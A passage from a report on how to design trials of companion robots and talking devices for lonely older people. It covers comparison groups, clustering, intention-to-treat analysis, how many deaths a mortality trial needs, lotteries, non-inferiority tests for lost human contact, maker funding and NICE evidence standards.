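| Comparison group | Question it answers | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Usual care | Does supplying the device help at all? | Whether attention or novelty produced the benefit |
| An inactive object, such as a soft toy | Does the interaction matter? | Whether a person would do better |
| Human calls or visits at the same cost | Is the device the best use of the money? | Whether either is better than nothing |
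| Human calls or visits, without the device, against the same calls with it | Does the device add anything to human contact? | Whether it helps people who have no other support |

*Humanoid robot intervention vs. treatment as usual for loneliness* describes a planned Canadian trial of 74 lonely residents of three care homes. Some will talk to a robot called Grace for half an hour twice a week for eight weeks, and the rest will receive usual care. With this comparison, any benefit could come from Grace's conversation or just from having something to do.

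Comparing the robot with an inactive object can separate these explanations. *Comparing the Stress-Reducing Effects of a Robotic Pet and a Weighted Toy* describes a University of Auckland plan to compare PARO with a weighted toy among 51 people. In Australia, a switched-off PARO served the same purpose. A talking device has no obvious equivalent, because a silent ElliQ gives the user little to interact with. The best substitute is probably the same device with its conversation turned off and its reminders, music and video calls left on.

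A public buyer also needs to know what else the money could do. *Implementing Affordable Socially Assistive Pet Robots in Care Homes* (Bradwell, Edwards and colleagues, 2022) describes a hospital trial in which 80 older patients kept a robot pet during their stay and 80 had 15-minute visits from a nursing student. Patients with the pet had less delirium and loneliness and fewer falls. But the pet stayed all day, and nobody matched the costs of the pet and the visits. If a device costs $500 a year and a trained caller costs $25 an hour, the fair comparison is 20 hours of calls a year, or about 23 minutes a week.

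One trial can cover several of these questions by assigning people to four groups: the device, the calls, both, or neither. Everyone then counts toward the estimates for both the device and the calls, so testing both takes few more people than testing one. Showing that the device works better or worse for people who also get calls would take about four times as many people, if that difference were as large as the device's own effect.

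### The LOVOT trial

The Chinese trial NCT07102017 shows how much depends on the choice of comparison group. It tests LOVOT, a robot that follows people around and coos when they speak. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Robotic Support for Enhanced Well-being (RoSEW)*, an early version of the trial's record on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, describes 60 care-home residents in three groups. The first group would spend 20 to 30 minutes with an active LOVOT five days a week for a month. The second would have a LOVOT that sat still and responded only to touch or nearby movement, and the third would have staff-led activities such as board games.

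A later version, which Syfrah (2025) reproduces, has different groups. In one, participants choose their LOVOT's voice and eyes in a "co-design ceremony," and a health professional tells them that the robot remembers them. In another, participants get the same robot with standard settings and a neutral introduction. Each robot group has 16 sessions over eight weeks, with loneliness measured until week 24. For the comparison group, the record lists 16 weekly visits from a professional over four weeks, which is impossible. The summary also gives 100 participants, while the enrollment field gives 90.

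The early design would have tested whether the robot's behavior matters. The later one tests whether personalizing it is worthwhile, which is useful to know, but it no longer compares an active robot with a quiet one. It improves on the early version by giving the comparison group individual attention and following people for longer. Neither version lists human contact as an outcome. With about 30 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, which is larger than the effect of the students' phone calls in Texas.

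The timing is also unclear. BiotechHunter's *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Robotic Support for Enhanced Well-being (RoSEW)* gives a start date of August 1, 2025, while the later record gives May 6, more than two months before the team first submitted the trial to the registry. Chang, in the published protocol, gives November 16, 2025 as the registration date, but the registry lists that as the date of an update. The explanation may be innocent, such as a change of plan before anyone had seen results. Registration exists so that readers don't have to guess, and a team that changes its groups should record when and why.

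### Assigning whole homes

Cluster randomization keeps residents in the comparison group away from the robots, and also from staff who have learned to use them. It needs more people, because residents of one home share staff, routines and infections, and so tend to have similar results. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the usual correction:

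increase in sample size = 1 + (people per home − 1) × correlation within homes

The correlation is 0 if residents of the same home are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they are identical. *Evaluating the effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of Dementia Care Mapping*, the protocol for a 16-month trial of a method of improving dementia care, assumed a correlation of 0.1. With 11 residents per home left at the end, the factor is 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2, so the trial needed twice as many people as one that assigned residents individually. The target was 750 residents in 50 homes. *Non-pharmacological, psychosocial MAKS-s intervention for people with severe dementia in nursing homes* measured correlations between 0.02 and 0.14 in 26 German homes, depending on the outcome.

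Bradwell and colleagues' own trial shows how hard it is to interpret deaths when a trial includes few homes. They gave robot cats and dogs to four care homes in Cornwall, England, in January 2020 and compared them with four homes that had none. Within four months, 15 of the 41 participants in the robot homes had died, compared with 5 of 42 in the others. If these were 83 unrelated people, chance would produce a gap this large in about one in 100 trials. Comparing the eight homes' death rates, which allows for similarities between people in the same home, raises that figure to nearly one in five. Eleven of the 15 deaths were in two nursing homes, during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Bradwell and colleagues asked staff about the deaths and found nothing to link them to the robots, although they warn that shared robots could carry infection.

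In private homes, researchers can usually assign individual clients, since one client's doll has little effect on another client across town. However, this can mismeasure how much the dolls replace visits. If a welfare office cuts everyone's visits because half its clients now have dolls, both groups lose the same amount of contact and the trial finds no difference. If the office moves visits from clients with dolls to clients without them, the trial shows a loss even though the total number of visits has not changed. Assigning whole offices would capture both effects.

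### Following everyone for at least a year

A year-long trial allows time for novelty to fade and for relatives to change their habits, and it puts the first and last questionnaires in the same season. The Australian videos of PARO showed pleasure fading within ten weeks. Staff in the Cornish homes reported no loss of interest in the pets over eight months, but those were only impressions.

The main analysis should be by intention to treat, which means keeping everyone in the group they were assigned to, even if they stop using the device. Suppose a device has no effect, and 100 of 1,000 people die in each group. In the device group, 200 people stop using it because they are ill, and 60 of them die. Among the 800 who keep using it, 40 die, or 5%. Comparing that 5% with the 10% in the other group would wrongly suggest that the device had halved the death rate.

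Including people who never used the device in the analysis makes a useful device look less effective. This is still the right estimate for a public buyer, who also pays for the unused devices. Researchers can estimate the effect on regular users separately, but they should not present it as the main result.

People who die have no final loneliness score, which makes questionnaires harder to analyze than deaths. Bradwell and colleagues described their analysis as intention-to-treat but left out all 20 residents who had died. Among the survivors, psychiatric symptom scores fell from 19.2 to 9.6 in the robot homes and rose from 16.6 to 19.4 in the comparison homes, on a 120-point scale. The robot group had lost 37% of its residents and the comparison group 12%, so the survivors may no longer have been comparable. The staff who rated symptoms also knew which homes had robots. A trial with many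 deaths should report them beside the scores and check whether the result holds under different assumptions about the missing scores.

### How many deaths a trial needs

The precision of a mortality trial depends on how many people die, more than on how many take part. With equal groups, the standard error of the logarithm of the hazard ratio (its typical error from chance) is about 2 ÷ √deaths. For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, the logarithm has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors from zero. Rearranging gives Schoenfeld's formula, which *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models* sets out in a more general form:

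deaths needed = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln hazard ratio)²

The number of participants needed depends on how often people die. *Mortality in long-term care residents* (MacRae, Ciminata and colleagues, 2024) reports that 24.2% of people who moved into Scottish care homes died within a year. The last column below uses an assumed death rate of 25% without the device.

| True hazard ratio | Deaths needed | Care-home residents followed for a year |
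|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 630 | 2,800 |
| 0.90 | 2,830 | 11,800 |
| 0.95 | 11,900 | 48,800 |
| 0.975 | 51,000 | 205,000 |

The ratio of 0.975 is the most relevant to a companion device because it matches the 2.5% reduction expected from a device that ends loneliness in 20% of lonely users, if loneliness itself causes their extra deaths. A trial in private homes, where fewer people die, would have to be larger still. If 15% of users die within ten years, it would have to follow about 340,000 people for the full ten years.

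These figures assume that every participant is lonely. If only half are, the average benefit is half as large and the trial must record about four times as many deaths to detect it. Screening people for loneliness before they enroll is therefore worth the effort.

A trial could be smaller if it enrolled people with a higher death rate. In Germany, 35.4% of new nursing-home residents died within a year, according to *Change over time in characteristics and survival of residents newly admitted*. At that rate, a trial would need about 8,300 people to detect a ratio of 0.90. But many of them would die too soon for a reduction in loneliness to affect their survival.

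Clustering raises the required sample size again. The correlation between deaths in the same care home is hard to guess. *StOP?*, a protocol for a trial in operating rooms, used 0.024 for deaths after surgery. With that value and 40 residents in each home, clustering multiplies the required sample size by 1.94. Detecting a ratio of 0.90 would then take about 23,000 residents in about 570 homes, roughly 20 times as many homes as in the Australian trial of PARO.

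A trial of 1,000 care-home residents would record roughly 250 deaths. If the device had no effect on mortality, the 95% confidence interval for the hazard ratio would run from about 0.78 to 1.28, which would rule out a large increase in mortality but not a moderate increase or decrease. A single device trial should therefore focus on loneliness, human contact, health events and harms, and its mortality data should be pooled with those from other trials.

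### Registers and lotteries

National registers make a very large trial affordable, because researchers can count deaths without visiting participants. In recent trials of a high-dose flu vaccine in Denmark and Spain, researchers randomly assigned older adults to the high-dose or standard vaccine and took the outcomes from routine health records. Joshua Nealon of Sanofi, which makes the vaccine, explains in *Alternative approaches to phase III clinical trials for vaccine efficacy and licensure* that an earlier trial had relied on mild illness because severe illness was too rare to study. Trials of companion robots have the same problem, relying on loneliness scores because deaths are too rare to study.

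The vaccine trials also show that a small trial can exaggerate a reduction in deaths. Vardeny (2026), in *Vaccine Clinical Trials*, reports that a Danish feasibility trial with 12,477 people found 49% fewer deaths with the high dose, though it was too small to test health outcomes. Only 62 people died, so the observed reduction had to be at least 39% to be statistically significant. The next Danish trial, with 332,438 people, found no reduction in deaths.

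Johansen, Modin and colleagues (2025) combined that trial with the Spanish one in *Effectiveness of high-dose influenza vaccine against hospitalisations in older adults (FLUNITY-HD)*. Of 466,320 people, 1,421 died after the high dose and 1,437 after the standard one. The estimated reduction in deaths was 1.2%, with an interval from a 6.3% increase to an 8.3% reduction. The total of 2,858 deaths is almost exactly the number needed to detect a hazard ratio of 0.90, so the study was too small to detect the 2.5% reduction that a companion device might achieve.

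A welfare program with more applicants than devices could choose recipients by lottery and later look up every applicant in the death register. If New York had distributed its 31,500 robot pets by lottery among 63,000 applicants, and 5% of the applicants died each year, about 3,150 would have died in the first year. That would be enough deaths to detect a ratio of 0.90 between the death rates of recipients and other applicants. A ratio of 0.975 would be detectable only after four in five applicants had died.

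Linking records can introduce errors. MacRae and colleagues used a national health number to connect care-home records with deaths, and excluded 3.9% of the records because they could not match them. A device program might hold better addresses and dates of birth for recipients than for others. It would then find more of the deaths among recipients, which would make the device look dangerous. Collecting everyone's details before the lottery prevents this. People who lose the lottery may also buy a device themselves, which makes the two groups more alike.

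Unless a lottery decides who gets a device, even a large register can be badly misleading, because caseworkers may give devices to the most isolated clients, or the healthiest clients may be the most willing to accept one. Registers also lack data on loneliness and visits, so a program would need to interview a random sample of its users and applicants.

### Staggered introduction

Some governments will want every site to have the device eventually. They can still randomize the order in which sites receive it and use the sites that have not yet started as the comparison. This design is called a stepped-wedge trial. Bradwell and colleagues planned one, but the pandemic forced them to simplify it.

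The analysis has to allow for changes over time. Suppose one group of homes gets robots in April, and its deaths fall from 30 in the winter quarter to 24 in the spring. In an equal number of similar homes still waiting for robots, deaths fall from 30 to 25. Most of the improvement came from the end of winter, so the robots prevented at most one death, not the six that a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute to them.

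Staggering the rollout across sites suits effects that appear quickly, such as shorter waits for help after a fall. It is a poor test of whether years of better companionship lengthen life, because no comparison group remains once the last site gets its devices. Sites may also change their behavior while they wait, for example by leaving a care job vacant because they expect robots.

### Pooled trials

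Several teams could instead run separate trials and combine the results. Detecting a ratio of 0.90 would take about 12 trials of 1,000 care-home residents each, and detecting 0.975 would take more than 200, before any allowance for clustering. Pooling works best when the teams agree on their methods beforehand, as the Danish and Spanish teams did. Johansen and colleagues combined each person's data in a preplanned analysis and found 8.8% fewer hospital admissions for flu or pneumonia with the high dose, whereas the Danish trial alone had been inconclusive.

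An average can also hide differences between trials. The estimated reduction was 23.7% in Spain and 5.9% in Denmark, and the Danish trial supplied about 70% of the participants. Companion devices differ much more than two doses of a vaccine. A pooled result for robot seals, talking dolls and chatbots might not apply to any of them, so each analysis should cover one type of device and one type of user. It should also include unpublished trials, because makers have little reason to publicize failures.

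### Testing for lost human contact

In a non-inferiority trial, researchers set the largest loss of human contact they would accept before the trial begins. They conclude that the device adequately preserves contact only if the confidence interval excludes any larger loss. Finding no statistically significant fall in contact is not enough to support that conclusion, because a small trial can miss a real fall.

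The Japanese trial of a robot with human operators would fail such a test because its interval included a loss of up to 7.6 of about 37 monthly contacts. That exceeds a limit of 10% (3.7 contacts) and even one of 20% (7.4 contacts).

The width of that interval implies a standard deviation of about 16 contacts, which gives the size of an adequate trial:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 16² ÷ 3.7² ≈ 290

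A few participants could lose all contact with other people without changing the average much, so a second test should set a limit on how many more become isolated. If 20% of participants would be isolated at the end of the year anyway, ruling out an increase of 8 percentage points requires about 390 people per group. If a quarter drop out, the trial would need to enroll a little over 1,000 people. It would need about twice as many if it assigned whole welfare offices with 20 clients each, instead of individuals, and the correlation between clients' outcomes within an office were 0.05.

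A device can more easily pass a non-inferiority test if the trial is run carelessly. People who never switch on the device can't lose social contact because of it, so including them makes the average loss look smaller. Researchers should therefore run the test on all participants and again on regular users alone, and require the device to pass both times. Forgotten diary entries can also hide a loss, because the data won't show a drop in visits that nobody recorded.

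### Makers and software updates

Makers have run or helped to run much of the research on their own products. Britain's Department of Health and Social Care says in *Developing evidence standards for digital technologies in adult social care* (2026) that much of the evidence on care technology comes from suppliers and that studies measure outcomes inconsistently. For *Robotic Pet Use Among Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, AARP and an insurer collaborated with Joy for All, which makes the robot pets.

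A maker can fund a trial of its own product without biasing the result. Sanofi funded the flu vaccine trials, but the outcomes came from public records and the pooled analysis followed a registered plan. Similarly, a maker could supply devices and technical help while an independent team assigns participants, collects the data and decides what to publish. The contract should guarantee publication whatever the result. The maker should have no say in which users answer the questionnaires, because the main weakness of the evidence for ElliQ was its reliance on a survey of satisfied customers.

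Software can change during a trial. In *Acceptability and usability of a socially assistive robot*, a French team added a large language model to its robot partway through the study, and users then found the conversation clearer and more natural. A similar change halfway through a year-long trial would make the result an average of two different products.

Researchers could freeze the software during the trial, but the results might then apply to a version that is no longer sold. They could instead allow updates and record their dates, which would test the maker's service as a whole. A better option for a major update is to give it to a random half of users first and compare the two halves for a few months. Updates are a particular problem in a staggered rollout, because sites that start later also start with newer software.

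### What evidence standards require

Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service on which treatments and technologies are worth using. Its voluntary *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* (2018, updated 2022) sorts products by what their makers intend them to do. Tier A covers systems that save money or staff time, and tier B covers messaging, health diaries and general health advice. Tier C covers products that give personalized health advice, send health data to professionals, or diagnose or treat a condition.

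Only tier C products have to meet the standard on evidence of effectiveness. For a product that treats a condition, NICE prefers a randomized trial and wants a comparison with the care patients currently get. A doll sold as a treatment for depression would presumably fall under this rule. The same doll sold for company and general health tips might belong in tier B, where a successful pilot could be enough. A maker can therefore reduce the evidence it needs by claiming less, even if buyers still assume the doll improves health.

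Some of the other standards are directly relevant to companion devices. Makers must describe whether a product would replace part of current care, complement it or add to it. This is the right question about substitution, but a description does not measure how much care the product actually replaces. Pilots should look for unintended harm to users and services. For products that change over time, the company and the evaluator should agree on how to monitor performance, and a change of purpose may require a new evaluation.

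NICE is now adapting the framework for social care and expects to publish the new version in spring 2027. According to the Department of Health and Social Care, buyers often rely on supplier demonstrations and word of mouth. The new framework should make studies easier to compare. But NICE's *Evidence standards framework for digital care technologies* says it will not assess or approve individual products, so a city choosing between dolls and telephone callers will still have to judge the evidence itself.

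Conditional funding would give makers a stronger reason to run trials. In January 2026 NICE endorsed eight digital products for asthma on condition that their makers produce enough evidence within three years (McCarty, 2026, *NICE offers conditional endorsement for eight apps for asthma*). Three years would be long enough to trial a companion device and follow participants for a year. A government could pay for the devices during that time, hand them out by lottery, and renew the contract only if loneliness falls and human contact stays within the agreed limit.
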